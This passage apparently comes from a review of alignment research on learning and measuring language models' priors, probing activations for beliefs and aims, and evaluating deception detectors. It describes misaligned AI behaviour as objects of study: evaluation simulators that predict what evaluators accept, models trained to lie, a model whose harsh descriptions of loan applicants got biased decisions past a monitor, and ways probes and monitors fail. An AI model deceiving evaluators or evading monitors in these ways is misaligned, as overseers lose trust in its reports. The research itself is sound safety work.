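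Christiano then argues that a random program is a poor prior even in a good language. An intelligent being that knew nothing about its surroundings could still improve on that prior by thinking. For example, it could ignore worlds where it wouldn't exist or where nothing it did would matter. Suppose describing some data directly takes 10,000 bits. If a program that reasons this way takes 3,000 bits, and describing the data using the prior it arrives at takes another 5,000, the indirect description is 2,000 bits shorter.

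He expects the simplest programs of this kind to have goals, and he has two worries about them. The first is that such a program may be trying to predict well only in a sense that doesn't extend to uncheckable questions, which would make it an evaluation simulator. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a critical account of his proposals, he thinks an evaluation simulator may be simpler than an honest model because it deals only with things the trainers can verify. The second is that the program may have an unrelated goal and predict well only as a means to it. It would lose this reason to be accurate once nobody could check its predictions. People who accept this argument call the prior malign.

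The interpreter improves the prior without having a goal, so it doesn't support the claim about goals. A program could also reason carefully about what to expect and output the result, and giving it some other goal ought to take extra bits. One reply is that many goals would lead a program to predict well for a while. If 1,000 such goals each took 5 bits more than plain prediction, together they would have about 31 times its weight (1,000 ÷ 2⁵). But nobody has counted the goals or the bits, and the odds could just as easily favour plain prediction.

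It is also unclear whether the argument applies to neural networks. Solomonoff's prior ignores how long a program takes to run, so it can give a high probability to a short program that would need billions of years, whereas a neural network does a fixed amount of calculation for each word. Training also doesn't choose programs by length. Christiano (2020) writes in *Learning the prior* that it may favour networks with small weights, networks that are easy to reach by small adjustments, or networks that still work when some units are switched off at random. A cunning sub-program that is short to describe could be very hard for training to reach.

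However, language models do contain something like a second learner. A model can often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. It shows that training can produce a network that learns from data in its own way, but not that the network has goals of its own.

Christiano was unsure how serious the problem would be in practice, but he saw a reasonable chance that it would matter. He concluded that developers should try to give the original system a prior so good that no sub-program could improve on it. In his example, the interpreter would add 100 characters and save none for someone who starts with the ordinary language.

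### Recovering a model's prior

Developers can also try to find out what prior a finished model has. They could ask it directly, but the prior it states may not be the one it uses. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) adapts a method that psychologists use on people, in which each answer becomes the basis of the next question.

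Suppose a learner thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a weather station is in a sunny region, where the sun shines on 90 per cent of days, and a 20 per cent chance that it is in a dull one, where it shines on 30 per cent. An experimenter tells the learner one day's weather at the station. The learner updates its probabilities and guesses a region at random in proportion to them. The experimenter then invents a day's weather typical of the guessed region, shows it to a copy of the learner that hasn't seen the earlier rounds, and repeats the process.

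If the first day comes from the dull region, the chance that the learner guesses "sunny region" is 53 per cent in the first round, 71 in the second and 77 in the third, and it settles at 80, which is the learner's prior. If the first day comes from the sunny region, the chance starts at 87 per cent and also settles at 80, because the influence of the starting point fades over the rounds.

Zhu and Griffiths used this method with GPT-4, running 100 chains of 12 rounds for each topic. To find its prior about men's lifespans, they told it a man's age and asked how long he would live. For the next round, they picked a random age between 1 and its answer. The answers about lifespans settled by the second round, while those about film earnings took 11 rounds.

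The recovered priors looked similar to those psychologists had found in people, although Zhu and Griffiths had to compare graphs by eye. One difference was that GPT-4 estimated the lengths of pharaohs' reigns more accurately than people, who overestimate them because they assume modern lifespans.

They also checked whether a recovered prior could predict GPT-4's other answers. In one test, GPT-4 judged how strongly a protein turned a gene on or off. Predictions from a Bayesian calculation with the recovered prior had a correlation with GPT-4's judgements of 0.86 for turning genes on and 0.79 for turning them off. With a prior that treated all strengths as equally likely, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.72. The improvement was modest, since the recovered prior gave a slightly smaller average error for turning genes on but a slightly larger one for turning them off.

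Finally, they applied the method to future events that GPT-4 tended not to predict directly. Its median dates were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars. In each round, they gave GPT-4 a date for an earlier milestone, such as human-level AI, picked at random between 2024 and its previous answer. If GPT-4's prior implies a different gap between the milestones than this random choice assumes, the chain won't settle on that prior, so these dates depend partly on the experimenters' assumption.

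### A prior that wasn't there

The method works only if the model draws its answers at random from its updated beliefs. In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu (2025) show what can happen otherwise, as in one of Zhu and Griffiths' experiments, where GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in another 100. Its answers drifted towards 0 and 100, as though it expected most coins to always land on the same side.

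Cui and Yu point out that a model with no such belief could produce this pattern. Suppose it always repeats the proportion it has just seen, so that after 7 heads in 10 it predicts 70 in 100. The experimenter then simulates ten flips of a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time and shows the model the result. Over successive rounds, the count might rise to 8, then 9, then 10. After ten heads, the model predicts 100, and every later flip is heads. Likewise, after no heads, every later flip is tails. A chain that starts with 7 heads will end at all heads 70 per cent of the time and at no heads 30 per cent of the time, regardless of any belief the model has about coins.

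They tested for this by changing the starting point, which shouldn't affect the result if the method is working. It did affect GPT-4o mini's result, in the way simple repetition would predict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers settled around 50 per cent from every starting point, which is a much more sensible prior for coins. All six models they tested gave stable results for lifespans.

Passing this test isn't enough either. GPT-4o avoided predicting zero heads, so its chains could get stuck only at all heads, and they ended there wherever they started. Cui and Yu don't think this means that GPT-4o believes coins always land heads. A recovered prior is more convincing when it also predicts the model's answers to other questions, a check Zhu and Griffiths attempted with genes.

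### Do models update as if they had a prior?

If a model doesn't weigh evidence in a Bayesian way, it may not have a single prior to recover. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether models are Bayesian using a condition called the martingale property. When the order of the observations doesn't matter, this property requires a model's predictions to stay the same, on average, after it is given data it generated itself.

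For example, suppose a forecaster whose prior treats all rates of sunshine as equally likely sees 30 sunny days out of 50. Its probability for the next day is 31/52, or about 60 per cent. If it imagines that the next day is sunny, its probability for the day after rises to 32/53, and if it imagines a dull day, the probability falls to 31/53. The average, weighted by how likely each case is, equals

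(31/52 × 32/53) + (21/52 × 31/53) = 31/52,

which is where it started.

Falck and colleagues gave models a series of observations, had them continue the series many times, and checked whether the average drifted. In one experiment, the models saw 50 results from simulated coins that landed heads 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the time. Most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian when they continued for 25 flips, though GPT-4 often didn't, and more of them drifted outside it when they continued for 100. In another, the models saw 100 numbers scattered around −1, and every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed with invented medical records, in which 70 per cent of patients with a symptom had a disease, compared with 30 per cent of those without it.

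Some of these failures may come from small errors that accumulate. A model with a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step has a 22 per cent chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63 per cent chance within 100. Falck and colleagues gave most weight to short continuations for this reason. A Bayesian could also fail the test by suspecting that order matters, for instance because the coin is wearing down. The results still count against the simple idea that a model combines a fixed prior with the examples in its prompt. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) found a similar drift when a model repeatedly answered the same multiple-choice question.

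Other tests compare a model's conclusions with its own stated beliefs. For example, a model with a stated prior of 30 per cent for sunshine should reach about 63 per cent after readings that it considers four times as likely on a sunny day as on other days. If it answers 50 per cent, it has reasoned as if its prior were 20 per cent, and we have two candidates for its real prior. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two models' final probabilities were consistently lower than their stated priors and likelihoods implied, though usually not by much.

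*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) calls the distance between a model's update and a Bayesian one the information processing gap. Chen and colleagues tried several ways of having models update on evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often gave better results on the final task than exact Bayesian calculation did. They conclude that the models' stated probabilities describe the world badly. A correct calculation from bad probabilities gives a bad answer, and the rule of thumb may draw on knowledge that those probabilities leave out. Making a model more consistent with its stated prior could therefore make it less accurate.

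Newer models do better in some respects. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models trained to reason before answering mostly obey the basic rules of probability within a single conversation, but often break them across conversations. Models updated inaccurately without such reasoning, but improved greatly at twenty questions when they used it, and most of their remaining errors were in arithmetic.

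It is less clear whether larger models are more Bayesian. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) found that larger pre-trained models update more coherently, but an earlier abstract of the same study used a different measure and reported the opposite. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models evidence over several turns of conversation. The larger ones updated better, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions.

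A model may also discard its prior very quickly. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models searched for the best option while receiving results one at a time. They seem to have overwritten most of their prior beliefs after the first result, and their later updates were more reasonable. For these models, the prior matters most before any data arrive, as when someone asks about sunshine that nobody has recorded.

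### From a prior to an aim

Even with a perfectly measured prior, we wouldn't know what a model is trying to do. Suppose an evaluation simulator takes part in Zhu and Griffiths' experiment. In each round it gives the answer it expects its evaluator would give, so the chain settles on what the simulator takes to be the evaluator's prior. An honest model with the same beliefs as the evaluator would produce the same result.

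GPT-4 may therefore resemble people because it learned to share their expectations, or because it learned to predict their answers. Zhu and Griffiths even suggest using language models' priors as stand-ins for human ones. GPT-4's accuracy about the pharaohs is some evidence that it wasn't imitating an ordinary person, but it could have been imitating a historian.

The same difficulty affects models that advise people. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) studies models that choose flights for users and notes that incorrect beliefs can lead to the same choices as correct ones. A good record of choosing flights therefore doesn't show what the model believes about the user, let alone why it makes those choices.

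The experiments also measure the finished network's prior about coins and lifespans, but the network's aim depends on the training algorithm's prior over networks. To study that second prior from outside, researchers would have to train many networks on the same data, test them on questions where different aims lead to different answers, and count how often each aim resulted.

### Letting people judge the assumptions

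Since measuring an unknown prior is difficult, developers could try to replace it with one they understand. Christiano proposed doing this with human judgement, an approach other researchers call imitative generalisation.

He begins with a set of past questions whose answers are known and a set of new questions whose answers are not. Developers usually train a network on the past questions and hope it does well on the new ones, so the network's own prior determines how it generalizes. If both sets were small, a person could study the past answers and answer the new questions without a network.

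If there were too many new questions for people to answer them all, people could answer a random sample and developers could train a network to predict how they would answer the rest. The network would never have to answer an unfamiliar kind of question, because its training questions would be drawn from the same set. People would use their own beliefs to apply what they had learned from the past to the new questions, rather than relying on the network's prior to do so.

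The remaining problem is that there may be billions of past examples, far more than a person could study. Christiano's solution is to condense them into a text *Z* of background assumptions, such as methods for extending trends and estimates of important quantities. People judge how plausible *Z* is on its face. They also predict the answer *y* to individual past questions *x*, taking *Z* for granted. Networks learn to imitate these judgements, and a search finds the *Z* with the highest value of

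log Prior(*Z*) + (sum over past questions of log *P*(*y* | *x*, *Z*)).

This is Bayes' rule in logarithms. Assumptions score highly when they are plausible in themselves and would have led people to predict the past correctly. People then use the best *Z* to answer a sample of the new questions, and a network imitates them to answer the rest.

Suppose a visiting scientist recorded the sunshine at the weather station on 20 warm, dry, windless days, and only four were sunny. The table uses natural logarithms to compare three possible texts. People who accept the first text give each of these days an 80 per cent chance of sunshine, and people who accept the second give it 20 per cent.

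| Background assumptions | People's prior | Log of prior | Fit to the records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, dry days are usually sunny | 25% | −1.4 | −26.6 | −28.0 |
| Warm, dry days are usually sunny, but a nearby lake causes fog when there is no wind | 5% | −3.0 | −10.0 | −13.0 |
| A list of the weather on those 20 dates | 1 in a billion | −20.7 | 0 | −20.7 |

The second text is better than the list. The list fits the records perfectly, but people have no reason to believe it before seeing the records, and they couldn't use it to answer questions about any other day. Using the second text, they would answer that an unrecorded warm, dry, windless day was probably overcast. Anyone who doubted this could read the assumption about the lake and go and check whether there is one.

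The finished network would be an evaluation simulator by design, since it predicts what people would answer. But these people would have much better information than the original evaluator, in a form that others can inspect. Users wouldn't need to know whether the network was trying to tell the truth, as long as it imitated people accurately and the people reasoned well from good assumptions.

### Objections to learning the prior

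Christiano acknowledged that finding the best text might be much harder than training a network in the usual way. The answers would also be limited by human ability, and might be worse than those of a person who had practised on the past questions for years. To go further, he suggested making *Z* as large as a library. People couldn't read it all, so two AI models would debate each question and quote the relevant passages.

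A year later he was less confident about this. A trained network has already condensed its data into its weights, so a text that held as much knowledge might have to look a lot like those weights, and people couldn't easily judge whether such a text was plausible. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, the researcher Geoffrey Irving also thought this was the likely outcome. Beth Barnes, who also worked on the idea, thought the direction was right but didn't think anyone had a version that would work. She compared the idea to translating a trained network's knowledge into a form that people can understand. If *Z* has to contain everything in the weights, the two tasks may be equally hard.

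Random sampling doesn't prevent rare failures either. In the comments on Christiano's post, Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a model that developers train on *N* answers and then use for 10*N* more from the same set. If each answer has a 1/(10*N*) probability of being catastrophic, the model has about a 90 per cent chance of giving no catastrophic answers during training, and about a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that his method controls only the average quality of the answers, and that developers would need another method to deal with rare failures.

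Another commenter asked how developers could safely learn a good prior with networks that might have a malign one. A sub-program with its own goals could try to influence which *Z* the search found. Requiring people to read the text gives some protection, but the protection weakens as the text gets longer.

Human priors can also be wrong. People who assumed modern lifespans would start with mistaken views about how long the pharaohs lived, and where no records existed to correct them, the network would copy the mistake. The method wouldn't make the assumptions behind an answer true, but it would make them visible, so people could argue about them.

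### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different remedy called Scientist AI, which would be designed to understand the world without trying to change it. The paper describes a research plan rather than a finished system.

Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model would generate theories to explain the data, and an inference machine would use them to calculate the probability of each possible answer to a question. In Bayesian terms,

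*P*(answer) = sum over theories of *P*(theory | data) × *P*(answer | theory).

Suppose one theory has a probability of 70 per cent and implies an 80 per cent chance that Tuesday was sunny. Another has a probability of 30 per cent and implies a 10 per cent chance. Weighting each theory's prediction by its probability gives 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 59 per cent. A system that used only the more probable theory would answer 80 per cent and be overconfident.

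Bengio and colleagues also want Scientist AI to try to explain why people write what they do. An ordinary language model trained on the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" learns that people write such things. Scientist AI would try to explain why someone wrote it, and would treat its truth as a separate latent variable. They recognise that calibration alone isn't enough, because a system could give perfectly calibrated probabilities for what people will say and still repeat their mistakes.

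Several proposals aim to stop the system from acquiring goals. Its training objective could be independent of how its answers affect the world, so that training wouldn't reward it for influencing people. Developers could also ask it what would happen in a world where it didn't exist. If it predicted the winner of a real election, for instance, publishing the prediction might change how people voted and make the forecast come true. The system couldn't make its forecast come true this way if the forecast were about a world without it.

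The training objective would have a single best solution, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues believe current AI systems become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power. Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI's planned action will cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

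Bengio and colleagues expect the system's prior to favour honest theories without hidden agendas, presumably because an agenda makes a theory more complicated. Christiano's argument suggests the opposite, because a theory that includes a reasoning agent could be shorter overall. Who is right depends on the language in which the theories are written. If that language already expresses good scientific explanations briefly, including an agent saves little, just as an interpreter for a programming language saves nothing for someone who already works in that language. So the safety of the design depends partly on choosing a good prior, which the universal inequality doesn't guarantee.

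Friedl and colleagues claim that their impossibility results cover systems like Scientist AI. Their definition of an agent requires only a rule for answering questions in each situation, so a system can meet it without having goals. An evaluation simulator doesn't need goals either, because a program can mechanically calculate what an evaluator would accept, just as it can calculate a square root.

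Bengio and colleagues could reply that the theorem about a perfect evaluator applies only to training that favours neither honest nor dishonest agents, while their objective has a single best solution. But that solution depends on the prior and on what the system's variables stand for. If the variable that developers label "sunny" stands for "a person would conclude that it was sunny", and training never includes a case where the two differ, the system can fit all its data and still give wrong answers elsewhere. To avoid this, the prior would have to favour the intended meaning.

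A predictor without goals would still be safer in one important way, because it would have no reason to choose its errors to gain power or avoid being caught. But it could make the same errors as a human evaluator. Suppose developers used one as a guardrail for the SmartVault, the imaginary building that protects a diamond. If the predictor had learned to predict whether people would think the diamond was safe, it would approve a plan to replace the diamond with a convincing fake.

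## Looking for beliefs and aims in a model's activations

A predictor that approves a plan to replace the diamond with a fake may still have computed that the real diamond would be gone. If so, that information is somewhere in its activations, which are the numbers its units produce while it processes a text. Developers can record every activation and run the model again with some of them changed.

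Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In each layer, every token has its own list of activations, often thousands of numbers long. Information only moves forwards through the text, so in "The wind gauge has jammed" only the activations for "jammed" can reflect the whole sentence. Researchers therefore usually look at the activations near the end of a statement to find out whether a model treats it as true.

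The numbers mean little to a person reading them, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads one piece of information from the activations without seeing the text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

probability that the statement is true = *σ*(*θ* · *φ* + *b*),

where *φ* is the list of activations, *θ* is a list of weights of the same length, *b* is a constant, and *σ*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*t*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose there are only two activations, *θ* is (2, −1) and *b* is 0. A statement with activations (1.5, 0.5) gets *σ*(2.5), or 92 per cent, and one with activations (−1, 1) gets *σ*(−3), or 5 per cent. Researchers can choose *θ* and *b* by showing the probe many statements already labelled true or false.

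### Searching for consistent answers

Nobody has labels for the statements we most want to know about. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore tried to find a probe without labels, using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Wen and colleagues later used a similar idea to search for coherent labels, but they worked with the model's outputs instead of its activations.

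The method, called contrast-consistent search, has three steps:

1. Turn each question into two texts, one answering "yes" and the other "no".
2. Record the activations for both. Subtract the average of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and do the same for the "no" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect which word is there.
3. Find the probe with the lowest average loss over all the questions, where

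loss = [*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + [the smaller of *p*(yes) and *p*(no)]².

Here *p*(yes) and *p*(no) are the probabilities the probe gives to the two texts. The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5, because otherwise a probe could get a perfect score by giving every text a probability of 0.5.

| *p*(yes) | *p*(no) | First term | Second term | Loss |
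|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the models' own answers. A probe trained on correct labels reached 84 per cent. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80 to 71 per cent. The method's accuracy on that model stayed above 80 per cent, so the activations still contained information that the answers no longer reflected.

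The loss doesn't show which of the two groups of statements is true. Burns and colleagues counted whichever choice gave the higher accuracy, so their method could never score below 50 per cent. They did suggest a way to identify the true group without labels.

### Features that go with truth

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tried the method on Meta's LLaMA 30B, using simple sentences and their negations. The probes achieved a very low loss but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time. In two of the three layers tested, their outputs averaged about 0.98 for ordinary sentences and 0.02 for sentences containing "not". These probes had learned to detect negation, even though Levinstein and Herrmann had subtracted the averages as the method requires.

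Better preparation of the data might fix this, but the loss would still be low for many features other than truth. Suppose the weather model represents how likely its evaluator is to accept each statement. If that likelihood is 99 per cent for "the sun shone" and 1 per cent for "the sun did not shine", a probe that reads off these numbers has almost no loss, whatever the weather was. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the texts, and that the method then assumes the next most prominent one is knowledge.

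Training probes on labelled statements doesn't solve the problem either. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell did this with 6,084 statements about six subjects, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with LLaMA 30B, the probes were right 69 to 88 per cent of the time on the six subjects. But on negated scientific facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18 per cent, so these probes seem to have partly ignored it. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training raised accuracy only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

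Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to a classifier trained to tell cows from camels on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. It may learn to recognise grass, and then call a cow on a beach a camel. The probes could have found features such as "true and contains no negation", "true and easy to verify online" or "believed by most Westerners". Including more negated sentences would help rule out the first. The others are harder to rule out, because researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled.

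A probe is a small version of the reporter in the SmartVault example. Both read a model's internal calculations, so a probe can fail in the same way, by reporting what a person would conclude instead of what the model believes. A linear probe is too simple to compute what a person would conclude, but if the model has already computed it, the probe only has to read it from the activations.

Even an accurate probe may not show what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong, then predicting the opposite. These forecasts are good, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, since he buys shares according to his own forecasts. Similarly, training rewards the probe for accuracy even if the model never uses the information the probe finds.

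### Four standards for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for calling an internal representation a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The table applies them to the probes that the same two philosophers trained on labelled statements.

| Standard | What it requires | How the probes did |
|---|---|---|
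| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right where the model ought to know the answer | Fairly well: 69 to 88 per cent on ordinary statements |
| Coherence | It respects logic and stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't | Badly: mostly worse than guessing on negated statements |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works across subjects | Fairly well for ordinary statements about a new subject |
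| Use | The model relies on it, as it would on a belief, to decide what to write | Untested |

Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing it. If a model believes that umbrellas keep people dry, it should recommend one when it rains. If researchers push its activations towards "false" for that belief and it recommends a newspaper instead, the model was probably using the representation. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark altered the activations that seemed to mark statements as true or false, and checked whether the model got worse at judging those statements. They also found that the direction marking truth could differ between positive and negative statements about cities, which is weak evidence against uniformity.

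The standards exclude many poor probes, but a representation of what the evaluator would accept could pass the first three whenever the evaluator is competent and consistent. In an evaluation simulator, it might also appear to pass the fourth, because changing it would change the answers. Herrmann and Levinstein recognise a related difficulty, which is that researchers can't say exactly how a belief should affect a model's answers without knowing what the model is trying to do, because more accurate beliefs help a model both to tell the truth and to deceive.

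Whether a probe works the same way across subjects matters most for questions nobody can check. If it does so for cities, animals and chemistry, we have some reason to rely on it for questions about sunshine. But researchers can test the probe only on subjects where they know the answers.

### Models with planted mistakes

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether a probe can recover the truth from a model that has learned to give someone else's wrong answers. They trained eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 models. Each learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was Bob. For example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, and he thinks the most populous city in any region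 is its capital.

A model that answers as Bob would is much like one that simulates a mistaken evaluator. The experiment shows whether a model that reports another person's opinion still has the right answer in its activations. It doesn't show that these models were lying, because some of the prompts ask whether Bob thinks a certain city is the capital, and his mistaken answer is then arguably the correct reply.

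In the hardest test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest ones. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is what guessing would give. They also needed two scores for comparison. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 when they compared it with the truth, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best method for recovering the truth scored 0.79, so it closed

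(0.79 − 0.53) ÷ (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

of the gap, or 75 per cent before rounding. It closed 89 per cent when the probe didn't also have to cope with harder questions.

This is good evidence that models can contain information that is missing from their answers, and that a probe can find it. The choice of layer matters, because probes in the middle layers usually matched the truth, while those in later layers sometimes matched Bob's answers. The consistency method of Burns and colleagues was supposed to have the advantage of learning from unlabelled questions, but it closed only 15 per cent of the gap when trained on all the questions, compared with 54 per cent when trained on Alice's easy ones.

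Mallen and colleagues also built an alarm that needs no examples of wrong answers. It learns the usual pattern of probe readings across all the layers for Alice's easy questions, then measures how far a new case is from that pattern. The best versions scored 0.95 at distinguishing Bob's hard questions from Alice's. Developers would have to decide how unusual a case must be to set off the alarm, and a hard question that the model answers truthfully may also look unusual.

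Because Alice is always right, tests with these two characters can't rule out that a probe trained on her answers may detect "what Alice would say" instead of "what is true". Human evaluators are right about easy questions but wrong about some hard ones. To find out whether a probe would follow the truth or an evaluator's answers, researchers could add a third character who answers the easy questions correctly but makes systematic mistakes on the hard ones, train the probe on her easy answers, and see whether it repeats her mistakes.

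The models were also taught the planted mistakes only after they had learned from ordinary text, and in most of the experiments this training changed them only slightly. When Mallen and colleagues trained all of the weights, the best method closed 69 per cent of the gap instead of 76 per cent. A probe might recover less of the truth from a model that had learned an evaluator's mistakes throughout its training.

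### Putting activations into words

Each of these probes detects only what its researchers chose to look for. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The training combined conversations about activations, classification tasks, and predicting the text that came before or after a set of activations. Adding more kinds of training data consistently improved the results, even in situations very different from those in training.

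One of their examples uses a model trained to play the word game Taboo, in which it has to get the user to guess a secret word, "tree", without using that word. When the researchers gave the model's activations to an oracle, the oracle described the goal of the game and named the word. The researchers could check this output because they had chosen both the goal and the word.

But an oracle can sometimes give the right answer without reading anything hidden. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that the oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. In Taboo, this text could include hints about leaves and branches, which might be enough to guess the word. If a prompt mentions that the wind gauge has frozen, an oracle could answer "the gauge has frozen" just by recovering the prompt. To show that the model had worked this out itself,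 researchers would need a case where the text alone wasn't enough to produce the answer.

An oracle is also a trained language model, and its trainers can grade its answers only on activations whose meaning they know. On other activations, it may be describing what the activations contain or giving the description its trainers would expect.

Anthropic compared these tools with simply asking the model, using models it had trained to lie. On the scale where 0.5 is guessing, the models averaged 0.82 when asked to judge whether their own statements were truthful, and Anthropic's best method of detecting lies reached 0.88. The models had learned to lie but not to defend their lies consistently, so a tool's success on them is only weak evidence that it would work on a model that tries to keep its secret.

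### Reading a plan and a goal

A model's aim should be easier to find when the model has a definite task that takes many steps. Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, as it moved through simulated grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The prompt showed the whole grid as text and told the model to reach a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid didn't significantly change the model's performance, so it wasn't just following habits such as "go right".

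The researchers trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations before it began to reason. Nonlinear probes identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. In 11-by-11 grids they reached 76 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for linear probes. The decoded maps showed the walls poorly, but placed the model and its goal within two steps of their true positions on average, even on the largest grids.

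Other probes predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. Before the model reasoned, the best one predicted the first move correctly 42 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7 per cent of the time, against about 0.1 per cent for guessing. After the model reasoned, accuracy on the first move rose to 66 per cent, but the longer plan and the map became harder to recover.

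The decoded maps also help explain the model's mistakes. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. Some matches could be coincidences, since there are only four possible moves and more than one may be right. Even so, they suggest that many mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

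Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always collected the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still collected it in 17 per cent of runs. Three quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time. It reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grids without a key.

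They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the task in the prompt. The model might also have wrongly believed that it needed the key. We can't tell from the decoded maps, because they had categories for walls, open squares, the model and the goal, but none for keys. The goal square was also in the prompt, so finding it in the activations shows that the model represented the square, but not that it wanted to go there.

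Arghal and colleagues place this work within propositional interpretability, the philosopher David Chalmers's term for describing how a system works in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as believing or wanting something to be true. "The sun shone on Tuesday" is a proposition. A model might represent it as a fact, as something its evaluator believes, or as part of a story. A probe that detects the proposition doesn't necessarily show which attitude the model has toward it.

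Changing the representations could help identify the attitude. Suppose researchers found one representation of whether it was windy and another of whether the evaluator thinks it was windy. They could change each separately and see how each change affects the answer.

| Change to the activations | Aim: describe the weather | Aim: give the answer the evaluator would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wind, from "windy" to "calm" | Answer changes | Answer stays the same |
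| Only the evaluator's opinion, from "windy" to "calm" | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |

This would be better evidence about the model's aim than any number of correct answers, but the experiment is difficult. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with those from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different square. The model's choices changed only when they did this in all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Replacing the activations in a single layer, at the kind of position where the probes had read the map, had no effect. So their experiments don't show that the decoded map meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use.

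### Which answers are deceptive?

Developers would also like a detector that warns them when a model is trying to deceive someone. To test one, they need examples of deception and honesty that they can label with confidence. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that there aren't yet enough such examples. They focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To apply that label, testers must already know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve, which is what they hoped to learn from its activations.

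Some behaviour misleads people without being an attempt to mislead them. A stick insect looks like a twig, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, without any thought of what its owner will believe. In an earlier experiment, a language model learned to describe loan applicants of certain nationalities more harshly, which got a biased decision past a monitor. The model may have planned this, or training may have given it a habit of criticising those applicants.

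Role-play makes labelling harder still. In one MASK scenario, the model is told that it is a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility under the White House, and the President asks whether the documents there are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, falsely replied that they were, in a scene where the agent snaps to attention and holds the President's gaze. The benchmark would count this as a lie, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was talking to the President. When they asked it who would probably write such prompts, it often answered that an AI safety researcher would. Some of the lying that MASK measures may therefore be role-play, though that could still mislead a user who didn't realise the model was acting.

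A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and then found it very hard to make it stop claiming to be Qwen. By contrast, telling it to stop role-playing almost always ended the roles it played in MASK. They think the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, its answer "I am Qwen" was false but honest, and a tester would be wrong to label it a lie.

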